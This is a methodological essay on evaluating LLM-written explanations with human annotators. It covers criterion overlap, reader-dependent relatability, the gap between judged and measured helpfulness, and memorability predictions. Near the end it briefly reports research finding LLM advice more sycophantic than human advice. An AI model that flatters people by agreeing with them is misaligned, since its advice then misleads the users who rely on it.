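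Using different annotators for each criterion is the best way to keep the criteria apart, but it doesn't fully work. In the worked example, a new group asked only about memorability could still choose the text they liked more, and A would still win 58% of the time. But they couldn't repeat an earlier answer, and they would have only one definition to keep in mind. Researchers should assign annotators to criteria at random, because otherwise a difference between the helpfulness and memorability results could just be a difference between the two groups.

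The drawback of giving each question to a separate group is that it triples the reading. The analogy study needs 900 answers under any layout, but annotators read 300 pairs in total if they answer all three questions together, and 900 if each question has its own group.

Another option, at no extra cost, is to keep the same annotators and vary which question comes first. Each criterion then comes first in a third of the judgements, and those answers can't be copies of earlier ones. If A does much better on memorability when that question comes last, annotators are probably carrying their answers over. With only 100 first answers per criterion, this check would detect only large effects.

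### Names and definitions

Annotators can't keep criteria apart if they don't know what the criteria mean, and researchers often leave the meanings unclear. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers from language-generation conferences between 2000 and 2019, which contained 478 evaluations of single criteria under 204 names. It grouped the evaluations by what they actually assessed, which reduced the 204 names to 71 criteria. "Fluency" alone had 15 senses, including grammaticality, readability and likeness to human writing.

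The number 71 is a matter of judgement. When the team tested how consistently they sorted evaluations into criteria, their agreement was never above 0.25. One reason was that the papers gave them so little information. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 had no definition of the criterion and 311 didn't include the question annotators had answered.

The term "fluency" still seems to be popular. In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers published up to 2025. Of those with a human evaluation, 22.5% mentioned fluency, more than any other criterion except "accuracy", which researchers use very loosely. A keyword search can't show whether researchers now mean the same thing by "fluency".

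Howcroft and colleagues also found 50 questions that combined two or more criteria, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. Annotators may weigh the criteria differently, and nobody can tell afterwards which one decided the answer. "Which explanation is more relatable and easier to remember?" would have the same problem.

A clear definition can still mislead if it doesn't match the criterion's name. In the tutor comparison, annotators judging conciseness were told to "select the side which is making better progress". This is probably a large part of why their answers had so little to do with length. It also makes the criteria likely to overlap, because a tutor who engages a student and scaffolds well will usually seem to be making progress. Someone who reads only that the LLM tutor won on "conciseness" will misunderstand what the annotators judged.

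### Testing the three questions

The questions in the analogy study look simple, but each has more than one reasonable reading.

"Which explanation connects better with your own experience or knowledge?" is unclear about what kind of knowledge counts. A nurse might choose the explanation that best fits what they know about hearts, which is closer to judging accuracy. A better version would be:

*Which explanation uses a comparison that is closer to something you know from your own life?*

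This points annotators to the pump and the bus depot. It also narrows the criterion, since an annotator who has only read about pumps may decide they don't count.

"Which explanation would do more to help a reader understand the heart?" doesn't say who the reader is. One annotator may picture a child and another a medical student. "Understand the heart" is vague too, because one explanation could be better on what the heart does and the other on the route the blood takes. Researchers could ask:

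*Which explanation would do more to help a 12-year-old who has never studied the heart understand how it moves blood around the body?*

Annotators still have to imagine the 12-year-old, but at least they are all imagining the same one.

"Which explanation are you more likely to remember?" leaves out both the delay and the thing to be remembered. A reader could remember the bus depot for years and forget what the buses stood for. There are at least two possible replacements:

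*A week from now, which comparison would you be more likely to remember?*

*A week from now, which explanation would you remember well enough to tell someone how the heart moves blood?*

The first version separates memorability from helpfulness more clearly, but a system could win by using a striking image that teaches nothing. The second is closer to what a teacher would care about, but it overlaps with helpfulness because readers can't pass on what they never understood. It may also seem odd to annotators who already know how the heart works. Neither version is right for every study, so researchers need to decide which kind of memory they care about before they collect any answers.

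In a small pilot, researchers can ask a few annotators to explain each choice after making it, and look for reasons that belong to another criterion. If several people say they would remember an explanation "because it was clearer", either the memorability question needs revising or those annotators need more training. Anand and colleagues included a similar step in recruitment, requiring candidates to justify their choices using the study's criteria before they could take part.

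## What does "more relatable" measure, and for whom?

"More relatable" measures how well a text fits a particular reader, and readers interpret the word differently. An annotator may take it to mean that the subject is familiar, that the text resembles their own life, that they recognise a feeling in it, or just that its tone is friendly.

### One pair, four answers

Suppose that one of the 100 concepts is how a vaccine works. System A writes:

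*A vaccine is like a fire drill. We've all stood in that car park without a coat! But when there's a real fire, everyone knows the way out.*

System B writes:

*A vaccine is like batting practice in cricket. Facing a new bowler is nerve-racking, and the batter reacts too late. After practising against that bowler, the batter is ready for the match.*

The annotator watches cricket every weekend but has never played. Their office holds several fire drills a year, which they find dull, and they get nervous whenever they have to do something for the first time.

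| Meaning of "relatable" | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject matter | B | They know far more about cricket than about fire safety |
| Likeness to their own life | A | They have been through many fire drills and have never faced a bowler |
| Recognising a feeling | B | They know the batter's nerves |
| Friendly tone | A | It is chattier |

Asking which comparison is "closer to something you know from your own life" rules out the last two meanings, but this annotator still has to decide whether watching cricket on television counts. Researchers could ask about "something you have done yourself" if they want to measure likeness, or "something you know a lot about" if they want to measure familiarity.

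Readers notice when a story's subject is familiar but its description doesn't match the life they know. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people in India to comment on LLM-written stories set in their own regions. One story described filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian household. A reader called this a stereotype, since many people there prefer tea.

### The same texts with different readers

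Now suppose that 60% of annotators know cricket and 40% don't. Everyone who knows it chooses B, and everyone else chooses A because they don't know what a bowler does. B wins 60% of the judgements, and a large panel will almost always choose it by majority vote. If the researchers recruit somewhere else, where only 40% know cricket, A will win instead. The texts are the same, so the vote only shows whether most of the annotators know cricket. Reporting only the winner also leaves out the 40% of the first group for whom B's explanation failed.

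With only three annotators, the result depends heavily on who takes part. If the researchers draw them at random from the first population, B wins the vote about 65% of the time and A wins the rest.

The split also affects agreement. If system B used cricket in every explanation, two randomly chosen annotators would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). That is the agreement expected by chance for a 60–40 split, so kappa would be zero. A researcher might conclude that everyone was guessing, even though agreement within each group was perfect. Showing annotators some pairs of texts twice would help to distinguish guessing from a stable split, because people who guess often change their answers and these annotators would not.

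Relatability therefore belongs to a text and a reader together, in the way that fit belongs to a shoe and a foot.

Large preference studies also find differences between groups of readers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare pairs of chatbots drawn from 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

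Relatability was not one of the criteria. Participants also chose their own topics, so part of the age difference may come from what they talked about. Still, relatability probably depends on the reader at least as much as general preference does.

### Stories adapted to each reader

If relatability depends on how well a text fits its reader, adapting the text to the reader should increase it. *Perfectly to a Tee* (Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 346 people aged 18 to 25. Participants picked a negative thought they often had, such as worrying about the future, and described their situation. Each then received, at random, either a human-written story about someone coping with that thought or a version that GPT-4 had adapted to their description. They rated their agreement with "I could relate to the experiences shared in the story" from 1 to 7.

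| Participants | Human-written story | Adapted story |
|---|---|---|
| 174 crowd workers | 5.16 | 5.75 |
| 172 students | 4.48 | 5.05 |

Students and crowd workers both rated adapted stories almost 0.6 points more relatable than human-written ones, and both differences were statistically significant. But crowd workers gave each kind of story about 0.7 points more than students did, so they rated the human-written stories slightly higher than students rated the adapted ones. The groups differed in several ways (58% of the crowd workers were women, compared with 15% of the students), and they may also have used the scale differently.

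The statement is well worded because it is about the reader's own reaction and refers to experiences instead of tone. A weakness of the design is that GPT-4 rewrote the stories as it adapted them, so some of the gain may come from the new writing.

Some participants thought the adaptation went too far. They said their stories repeated their own details so closely that it seemed improbable anyone else had been through the same thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reflecting the main aspects of a person's experience without copying their situation. (One of the three people they cite for this complaint has a participant code that marks a reader of an unadapted story. Either the code is wrong or a story can seem tailored by coincidence.)

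Each participant read only one story. In a pairwise study, annotators would see their own details in only one of the two stories and could easily guess which one the model had adapted. Those who take "relatable" to mean "similar to me" might choose the story that resembles them more even if they didn't believe it, so researchers should ask separately which story is more believable.

### Relatable examples in science threads

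In *I never would have thought to say this*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2025) studied social media threads that explain science. GPT-4 wrote threads on 15 topics, some built around an everyday example and some without one. The 35 readers, all students or recent graduates from other fields, rated each thread from 1 to 5 on how engaging, relatable, understandable and easy to follow it was. Threads with an example averaged a total of 15.8 out of 20, compared with 13.0 for those without.

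Readers generally preferred the examples, but the total doesn't show how much of the gain came from relatability. The researchers also defined "relatable" as referring to the example, so readers had little to rate in a thread without one.

The results on understanding are limited too. Readers rated their own understanding and took no test, so the results don't show whether people learn more from a relatable text. In interviews with eight of the readers, four said the examples helped them see why a topic was important, five said the examples helped them make sense of their own experiences, and three found some examples unnecessary.

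One thread used a child playing with bubbles to explain thin-film interference, the effect that gives soap bubbles their colours. A reader said the example "doesn't really pertain to me in any way." He had presumably seen bubbles, so this looks like another case of a subject that was familiar to the reader but not part of his life.

Li and colleagues recruited only people who identified as culturally American and spoke English as their first language, because the threads imitated posts full of American references. This was a sensible way to match readers to texts, but the results provide little evidence of how well the examples would work elsewhere.

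### Relatable to you, or to the intended reader?

In *Beyond Numbers* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2024), people used an AI tool to explain large numbers through comparisons. One participant compared the melted ice in Greenland to 40,000 years of water flowing over Niagara Falls. One of the two experts who reviewed the work praised the comparison's impact, but the other worried that readers might not know Niagara Falls.

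Comparing melted ice to Niagara Falls works only for readers who know roughly how much water goes over the falls. Readers who have never heard of the falls learn only that a lot of ice has melted, and the same may be true of those who know them only from photographs.

The expert who worried was making a prediction about other people. Annotators do the same if researchers ask about the intended reader:

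*Which explanation is more relatable to you?*

*Which explanation would be more relatable to a 12-year-old in Texas?*

A cricket fan in London could reasonably answer B to the first question and A to the second. If the question is only "Which is more relatable?", some annotators will answer for themselves while others will answer for an imagined reader, and the win rate will mix the two kinds of answer.

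The first question gives misleading results if the annotators don't resemble the readers. The second depends on how well annotators can take someone else's perspective, which people do imperfectly. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' emotion labels for online posts with the writers' own. When emotions were grouped into broad categories, annotators who were demographically similar to the writer identified a median of 60% of the emotions the writer reported, compared with 56% for other annotators. A post-by-post analysis gave a much larger gap, 100% compared with 50%. Recognising an emotion and predicting what someone will relate to are different tasks, but both require knowing how another person sees things.

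Naming an audience may not be enough to make people think about its experiences. Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, asked university students to explain an energy curve in language suitable for second graders, who are about seven. The researchers expected comparisons with children's everyday lives, but the students seldom used analogies. They produced many when asked to explain the curve through everyday contexts of their own choice. The second instruction was more direct, so the result doesn't prove that the students couldn't imagine a child's life, but it suggests that when a question names a 12-year-old in Texas, annotators should also be told to consider what that child is likely to know.

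When possible, researchers should recruit the intended readers and ask which text they relate to more. If researchers have to ask other people, they should report the answers as predictions of what the intended readers would say.

### Scales from research on stories

Persuasion researchers have scales for several reactions that people might call "relating" to a story. *Hey, that could be me* (Ooms, Hoeks and Jansen, 2019) used four of them, with answers from 1 to 7. In the statements below, X is the main character.

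| Scale | Sample statement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived similarity | "X has background similar to mine" | Likeness to the reader |
| Identification | "I could feel the emotions X portrayed" | Sharing the character's feelings and point of view |
| Self-referencing | "During reading, I related the narrative to myself" | Connecting the story with one's own life |
| Transportation | "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" | Absorption in the story |

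Their results show why it is useful to separate feeling similar to a character from identifying with one. The 582 participants each read a story about a cancer patient aged either 22 or 50. Students felt more similar to the younger patient and identified with them more. Adults over 40 felt about equally similar to both (3.02 for the younger patient and 2.98 for the older one) but identified more with the younger one (4.55 against 4.04). The researchers suggest that some of these adults had children of the younger patient's age. If these adults had been asked which story was more relatable, their answer would probably have depended on whether they were thinking of similarity or identification.

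Using several statements for each reaction also lets researchers check whether the answers are consistent with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. Alpha was between 0.76 and 0.89 for the four scales, which is good enough for most research. But a scale that works with one audience may not work with another. *‘How Did That Make You Feel?’* used a nine-statement transportation scale with Latinas who had watched a video about hereditary cancer risk. Alpha was only 0.5, and the researchers had to drop three statements to raise it to 0.7.

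Most of these statements need a character. The identification scale in *Empowering Stories*, for example, asks whether people felt happy when good things happened to the protagonist, which makes no sense for a pump. Self-referencing is the easiest to adapt to analogies:

*Which explanation reminded you more of your own experiences?*

*Which explanation did you relate more to yourself?*

These are new questions, so evidence for the original scale does not automatically apply to them. Researchers could include both in a pilot and check whether annotators usually choose the same text each time.

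### Recruiting readers and reporting by group

Researchers should decide who the texts are for before recruiting annotators. In the main part of their study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages, asked which place each person knew culturally, and had LLMs write stories set there. The six models' average relatability ratings ranged from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. The annotators found cultural or other errors in 88% of the stories. Outsiders would probably have missed many of these. In an earlier phase, for example, a reader noticed a story in which stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sold chicken, contrary to religious custom.

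Nationality alone is a weak guide to what a person will relate to. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed people in five countries, including India, and found that preferences varied widely within each one. It is better to ask people about the subject the texts refer to. Bernstein and Sibia recommend asking students what they know as well as what interests them, so a background question might be "Could you explain what a bowler does?" Asking this just before the judgements would draw attention to cricket, and if it were asked afterwards, people's choices could influence their answers. One solution is to ask a few days earlier, among questions on other topics.

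Suppose that annotators make 300 judgements on pairs in which only system B uses cricket:

| Annotators | Judgements | Choices for B | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know cricket | 180 | 144 | 80% |
| Don't know cricket | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| All | 300 | 168 | 56% |

The overall 56% applies only to an audience in which 60% of readers know cricket. If 10% of the intended readers know it, B's expected win rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%. Petrova and colleagues used a more complex version of this method to match their results to census data. The adjustment assumes that the annotators in each group would choose like the intended readers in that group, but cricket fans in London may choose differently from cricket fans in Texas. For a teacher whose pupils have never seen a match, the 20% is more useful than either combined figure.

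Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results, because if they try enough ways of dividing people, some will show a difference by chance. They can also look for groups in the answers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated which features of creative writing each reader preferred and found that readers fell into distinct profiles. This approach could reveal differences that researchers hadn't thought to ask about, but they would need to check the profiles on new pairs of texts before relying on them.

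## Does the text judged more helpful help people more?

In the few studies on this question, the text judged more helpful did not reliably help people more. In the most direct test, people chose between two plans for answering a question, and the plan most of them chose was the more helpful one only slightly more than half the time.

Judged helpfulness is people's opinion of how much a text helps. Measured helpfulness is the difference the text makes to what people can do or understand. How to measure it depends on the kind of text:

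| Text | Judged helpfulness | Measured helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the heart | Readers choose the explanation that would teach more | Readers answer questions about the heart |
| Plan for a maths problem | People choose the plan that would help them more | People follow a plan, and researchers record their answers and times |
| Advice about a career | People say which advice is more useful | Researchers compare how people are doing later, with and without the advice |

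Advice is the hardest of these to measure. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. But the discussions had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversations. People presumably follow advice because they find it convincing, so the 75% is closer to a judgement of the advice than to a measure of its benefit. Well-being is a blunt measure, though, since advice could improve someone's CV without making them happier. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* also reports that the follow-up came after only two weeks, which is very soon to expect results from a career change.

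### Choosing a plan and then using one

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people work on 300 questions, half maths word problems and half trivia questions that required several facts. LLMs wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. Participants saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly, or called it a tie. The researchers then gave them one of the two plans at random. Participants had three minutes to follow it, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to use a plan.

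The researchers call these choices "preferences", but they asked participants which plan would help, so the choices are judgements of helpfulness. Random assignment matters because nobody could try both plans. After using the first, a participant would already know the answer.

For each attempt, the researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took. Average scores would partly reflect who happened to get which plan, so they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In simplified form, the chance of a correct answer is

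P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(s − h)))

Here s is the person's skill, h is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and d is how sharply skill affects the result. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If d is 1 and their skill is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Because both plans are for the same question, the one with the lower h is more helpful. The model treats time similarly, but only for correct answers, since a slow failure could mean confusion or persistence. The conclusions were the same when the researchers used only accuracy, only time or simple averages.

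The table shows how often different predictors picked the plan that helped people more. Guessing would score 50%.

| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of participants | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help people | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models (trained to score answers for helpfulness) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Which plan worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

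With 150 questions of each type, these figures have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The participants' results are therefore compatible with both guessing and a modest ability to spot the better plan. Most of the differences between the predictors are too small to mean much.

Each person might know what helps them even if the majority is wrong about what helps most people. Balepur and colleagues tested this by comparing participants who received the plan they had picked with those who received the other one. Accuracy and speed rarely differed clearly, so giving everyone their preferred plan would probably not have helped.

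### What made a plan look helpful

Participants preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. For trivia, they also preferred plans that reused words from the question. For maths, they preferred repetitive wording, perhaps because it looked structured. Together with a readability score, these features explained about 12% of the variation in preferences for maths and 14% for trivia, but none of the variation in helpfulness for maths and about 5% for trivia. Shorter trivia plans did tend to help more.

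In one maths question, participants had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game. She scored 345 points in 15 games, and in each game she made four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-pointers. One plan used season totals. It subtracted 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers from 345, which left 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, then divided by 15 games to get three. The other plan worked per game. It divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points, then subtracted 14, which left nine points, or three three-pointers. Most participants preferred the plan with season totals, but only 30% of those who used it answered correctly, while everyone who used the per-game plan did. The smaller numbers in the per-game plan may have made mistakes less likely.

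Other problems were almost impossible to foresee. The more popular of two trivia plans used the phrase "biggest box office hit" for the film a director was best known for, and five people who searched for that phrase landed on an irrelevant page. The less popular plan used "major films" instead and worked every time.

Checking the plans for errors wouldn't have solved this, because in 100 failed attempts by people and the GPT-4o agent, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. One person had to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven.

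Judgements of helpfulness can also depend on things outside the text. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated an LLM's responses as more useful when they waited nine seconds for them instead of two. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of 162 people, concludes that users' evaluations of LLMs reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. These are good reasons to show both texts at the same speed and to hide which system wrote which.

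### Were the plans different enough?

People can't spot the better plan if the two are equally good, and that may have been true of many pairs. The researchers report that the better plans led to clearly better results than the worse ones. But they sorted the plans by their results first, which would produce a gap even if the results differed only by luck.

Luck probably also affected which plan counted as more helpful, since only about seven to nine people tried each one. If a quarter of these labels were wrong, participants who could identify the truly better plan 60% of the time would match the labels only 55% of the time (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%). Participants could therefore be moderately good at judging plans despite these results. They are unlikely to be very good at it, because participants who were always right would still match 75% of the labels.

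The study also covers only questions with a single correct answer and a short time limit. People might be better at judging plans for familiar tasks, such as organising a trip, or worse at judging plans whose results take months to appear.

### Analogies in a biology and physics class

Explanations by analogy may have a similar problem. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 students aged 15 to 17 at a Chinese high school on four concepts they had not yet studied: blood sugar regulation, the immune response, nuclear fission and fusion, and wave-particle duality. All the students received textbook explanations, and a randomly chosen group also received analogies written by GPT-4o. Both groups answered 20 multiple-choice questions with the materials in front of them and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded five incomplete test papers,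 leaving 22 students in each group.

Students with analogies scored higher in biology (p = 0.042) but not in physics, and were significantly more confident in both. Confidence differed most for wave-particle duality (p = 0.025), where the analogy did not significantly improve accuracy. Within each group and concept, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was never stronger than 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

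The biology result (p = 0.042) is weak evidence that analogies help, because the researchers also ran tests for each concept and question, so one such result could easily be luck. The study also can't show that analogies suit biology better than physics, because both biology analogies were correct, while one physics analogy contained errors and the other relied on imaginary objects.

Even a correct analogy could mislead students. The analogy for the immune response left out which cells recognise foreign substances, and on a question about this, students who had the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than those who didn't. Two of the four students interviewed from the analogy group said they read the analogy first and didn't return to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. A reader who judged that analogy by how clear it felt would probably have called it helpful.

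This study is less direct evidence than the one on plans, because confidence in an answer is different from a judgement of helpfulness. But it shows that an explanation can make people feel they understand more without improving their answers.

The researchers also ran a one-week field study in which two teachers used analogies with one class of 25 and taught another class as usual. The teachers could choose and edit the analogies. The physics teacher reported that the class taught with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a homework assignment. This is encouraging, but there was only one class on each side and the teachers knew which class had the analogies, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the analogies.

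### Analogies that experts rated

*It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) collected 600 analogies from 100 crowd workers, meant to explain an AI system's decisions, such as why it classified a photo as a bedroom. Experts rated a sample of the analogies and found the simpler, more familiar ones more helpful. The study didn't test whether the analogies improved understanding.

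*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024), a longer version, added that test. It also reports that the five experts barely agreed on which analogies were helpful (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14). They rated the helpfulness of one analogy, between lemons in high-calorie food and hair on humans, as 1, 5, 5, 1 and 2.

In the new experiment, 280 people decided whether skin lesions were cancerous with help from an AI system that was right on 10 of 14 images. Some saw only its advice, and others also saw explanations based on features of the lesion. Afterwards, those who saw explanations had to say which features pointed to cancer and which to a harmless lesion. The table shows their scores on this task, from 0 to 1, and the share of correct decisions.

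| What participants saw with the advice | Understanding | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Not tested | 63% |
| Each feature and the strength of the evidence | 0.55 | 64% |
| A sentence on what each feature indicates | 0.58 | 65% |
| The sentence and an analogy | 0.56 | 62% |
| The sentence, with an analogy on request | 0.52 | 63% |

The analogies did not improve understanding (p = 0.616) or decisions (p = 0.703). Participants who rated the analogies as more helpful trusted the AI system more, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, but their ratings were not significantly related to how they used its advice.

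The experiment by He and colleagues doesn't settle whether analogies that people rate as helpful teach more than others. They chose analogies for being correct and simple, then picked the final set by hand. They didn't select for rated helpfulness or compare highly rated analogies with poorly rated ones.

The analogies also explained little. One compared a feature that is a definite sign of cancer to a beak, which is a definite sign of a bird. Readers already know what "a definite sign" means, so they learn nothing new about the lesion. A participant complained that it was "essentially saying water is wet". The pump and bus depot analogies describe how something works, so they are more likely to improve understanding.

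### Putting numbers in perspective

Comparisons can also make large numbers easier to grasp. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, tested three ways of producing them. For a $100 million cut to the US military budget, the three comparisons were about $0.30 per person in the United States (from a simple rule), the cost of a private jet (from a database built by crowd workers) and about 0.01% of the military budget (from a system that took account of the surrounding text).

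Sixty-two people each read 17 passages from news articles, imagined they were the writer, and chose which comparison, if any, they would add to help readers. They chose the rule's comparison 24% of the time, the context-based one 24%, the crowd workers' one 17%, and none 35%. Without the option to choose none, the researchers wouldn't have learned that people often saw no use for any of the three.

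These percentages measure what writers expect to help readers, not what readers understand. In a follow-up, 15% of the explanations said that a comparison was easy to relate to oneself, which sounds more like relatability than helpfulness. One participant liked a comparison because it was "an interesting piece of information". Earlier experiments that Cao and colleagues cite found that such comparisons can help people estimate quantities and notice errors in published figures, but this study doesn't show that the most popular strategy helps most.

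### When people's judgement is the right measure

Sometimes the reader's satisfaction is the goal. If a museum wants visitors to enjoy its display about the heart and feel that they got something out of it, the right evidence is their opinion of two labels rather than a test of what they learned. Even when learning is the goal, people have to be willing to use a text. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), learners were very positive about the feedback, the learning gains were small, and those who were more inclined to ask for it did better on the final test. Balepur and colleagues warn that considering only what helps people could lead to a paternalistic "eat your veggies" approach, and suggest also making helpful plans more appealing.

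In other cases, nobody can observe the outcome. Someone who follows advice to turn down a job will never know how the job would have gone. Researchers can still compare large groups, as Luettgau and colleagues did, but a small study of career advice may have nothing better than judgements. It should then report only that people "judged A more helpful", not that A helped them more. The distinction matters particularly for advice, because people may like being agreed with. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which LLM advice was more sycophantic than human advice.

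A test can also be a poor measure of how much a text helped. Five multiple-choice questions can't cover everything a student might learn about the immune response, and they don't measure whether an analogy made the student want to read more. If judgements and test scores disagree, researchers should consider whether the test left out something important before they dismiss the judgements.

### A cheap check

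Researchers don't need to measure helpfulness for every annotator. They can ask a random subset to use one text before judging the pair, and have the rest judge as usual. In the analogy study, 30 annotators could each judge ten pairs on helpfulness, which gives the planned 300 judgements. Half of the annotators would follow these steps for each pair:

1. Read one of the two explanations, chosen at random.
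2. Put it away and answer a question about the concept, such as where blood goes after it leaves the lungs.
3. Read the other explanation and choose the more helpful one.

The extra work is 150 test answers, perhaps a few hours in total, whereas the plan study cost $4,000. People in the subset should not judge relatability or memorability on the same pairs, because taking a test could affect those judgements too.

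The questions should cover what a learner needs to know, and someone should write them before seeing either explanation. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, GPT-4o drafted ten questions per summary and three medical annotators picked four, all answerable from the summary. That is sensible for testing whether people understood one summary, but when comparing two systems, questions drafted from system A's explanation would favour system A. It also helps to have a few people answer without reading any explanation. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that model judges rated highly gave learners no advantage over working things out alone. The researchers could not have found this by comparing the explanations only with each other.

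Imagine that annotators who only read the explanations choose A 61% of the time, while those who used one first choose A 45% of the time. People answer correctly 64% of the time after reading A and 76% after reading B. With 150 judgements in each group, the 16-point drop in A's win rate is larger than its margin of error of about 11 points. The 12-point difference in test scores is smaller than its margin of about 15, so it doesn't show that people learn more from B. Researchers would have good reason to doubt A's 61% and to run a larger test before claiming that A is more helpful.

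Using a text can change people's opinion of it even without a test score. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), some novices could use LLMs for laboratory tasks and others could use only the internet. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM users became less convinced that the models had helped them, while the others became more convinced that they would have helped. Annotators who spend a few minutes with an explanation of the heart get much less experience than novices do in six weeks in a laboratory, but they may still notice that they can't answer a question they expected to find easy.

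## Can people tell which text they will remember?

In the few studies that have checked, people's guesses about what is memorable were at best moderately accurate. For short sentences, judged and measured memorability correlated at only 0.24. For photographs, the correlation was slightly negative, although people did better when predicting their own memory for pictures they had just studied.

### Recognising, recalling and catching on

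"Memorable" can refer to at least three outcomes, and a text can achieve one without the others.

| Outcome | Example | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A reader sees the bus depot explanation again and knows they have read it before | Mix old texts with new ones and ask which are old |
| Recall | A reader explains from memory how the heart moves blood | Ask a question and score the answer |
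| Catching on | Teachers and pupils start calling the heart "the depot" | Count how often people quote the phrase |

Recall is usually harder than recognition. In the paper *Prioritizing meaning*, readers recalled slightly less than a third of the sentences they had studied.

Recognition and recall can also favour different content. Sentences with unusual meanings are easier to recognise, but *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) found that people who retold a story were more likely to include the parts closest in meaning to the story as a whole. A reader might therefore recognise an odd detail about the bus depot but leave it out when explaining the heart a week later.

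### The repeat-detection experiment

The best-known measurements of memorability come from *What makes a photograph memorable?* (Isola, Xiao and colleagues, 2014). In a game, online workers saw a stream of photographs for one second each and pressed the space bar whenever they saw one for the second time. The game repeated the 2,222 photographs being measured for memorability after about 100 images, or roughly four minutes. It repeated other photographs within seven images to check that workers were paying attention.

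A photograph's score is the percentage of people who noticed its repeat. The average score was 67.5%, with about 78 people per photograph. To see whether different people remember the same photographs, the researchers repeatedly split the workers into two random halves and compared the scores from each half. The correlation was 0.75, so some photographs are easier for most people to recognise, at least in this game.

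Clark, Tuckute and colleagues (*Meaning distinctiveness as a key predictor of sentence memorability within a noisy representation account*, 2025) used the same method with 500 people and 2,500 six-word sentences. They counted a response as correct if the person pressed the button for a repeated sentence or didn't press it for a new one. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 out of 1, and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56.

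The olive oil sentence has a distinctive meaning. The researchers measured distinctiveness by using a language model to represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculating its average distance from many other sentences. More distinctive sentences were easier to recognise. In the McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others*, the researchers explain that memories are imprecise, so people easily confuse a sentence with others that mean nearly the same thing. In the 2025 results, the memorability of the individual words had about as strong an effect as distinctiveness (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.31), although the article calls meaning the most important feature.

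Can people see this coming? Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, report that people's judgements of how memorable the sentences were had a correlation of 0.24 with the measured scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation r can be turned into the share of pairs that people would get right:

P(right) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.24, the sentence that people judged more memorable would be the easier one to recognise in about 58% of pairs.

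Imprecision in the memory test explains little of this weak result. Memory scores from the two halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.56, which implies that even perfect judgements would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the measured scores. Correcting for this raises the correlation for people's judgements from 0.24 to only about 0.28, equivalent to choosing the more memorable sentence in 59% of pairs. A bigger limitation is that the study tested recognition of single sentences within one session, so it is weak evidence about whether people can predict what they will recall from a whole explanation a week later.

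### Were guesses about photographs useless or backwards?

Isola and colleagues also asked 30 people about each photograph, "Is this a memorable image?" They asked another 30 whether they would realise they had seen it before if they saw it in the morning and again that evening. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.76, so people shared an idea of what makes a photograph memorable.

That idea was wrong. The eight photographs that people judged most memorable averaged 70% in the game, while the eight they judged least memorable averaged 74%. Annotators who all prefer the bus depot on memorability may likewise share a mistaken belief.

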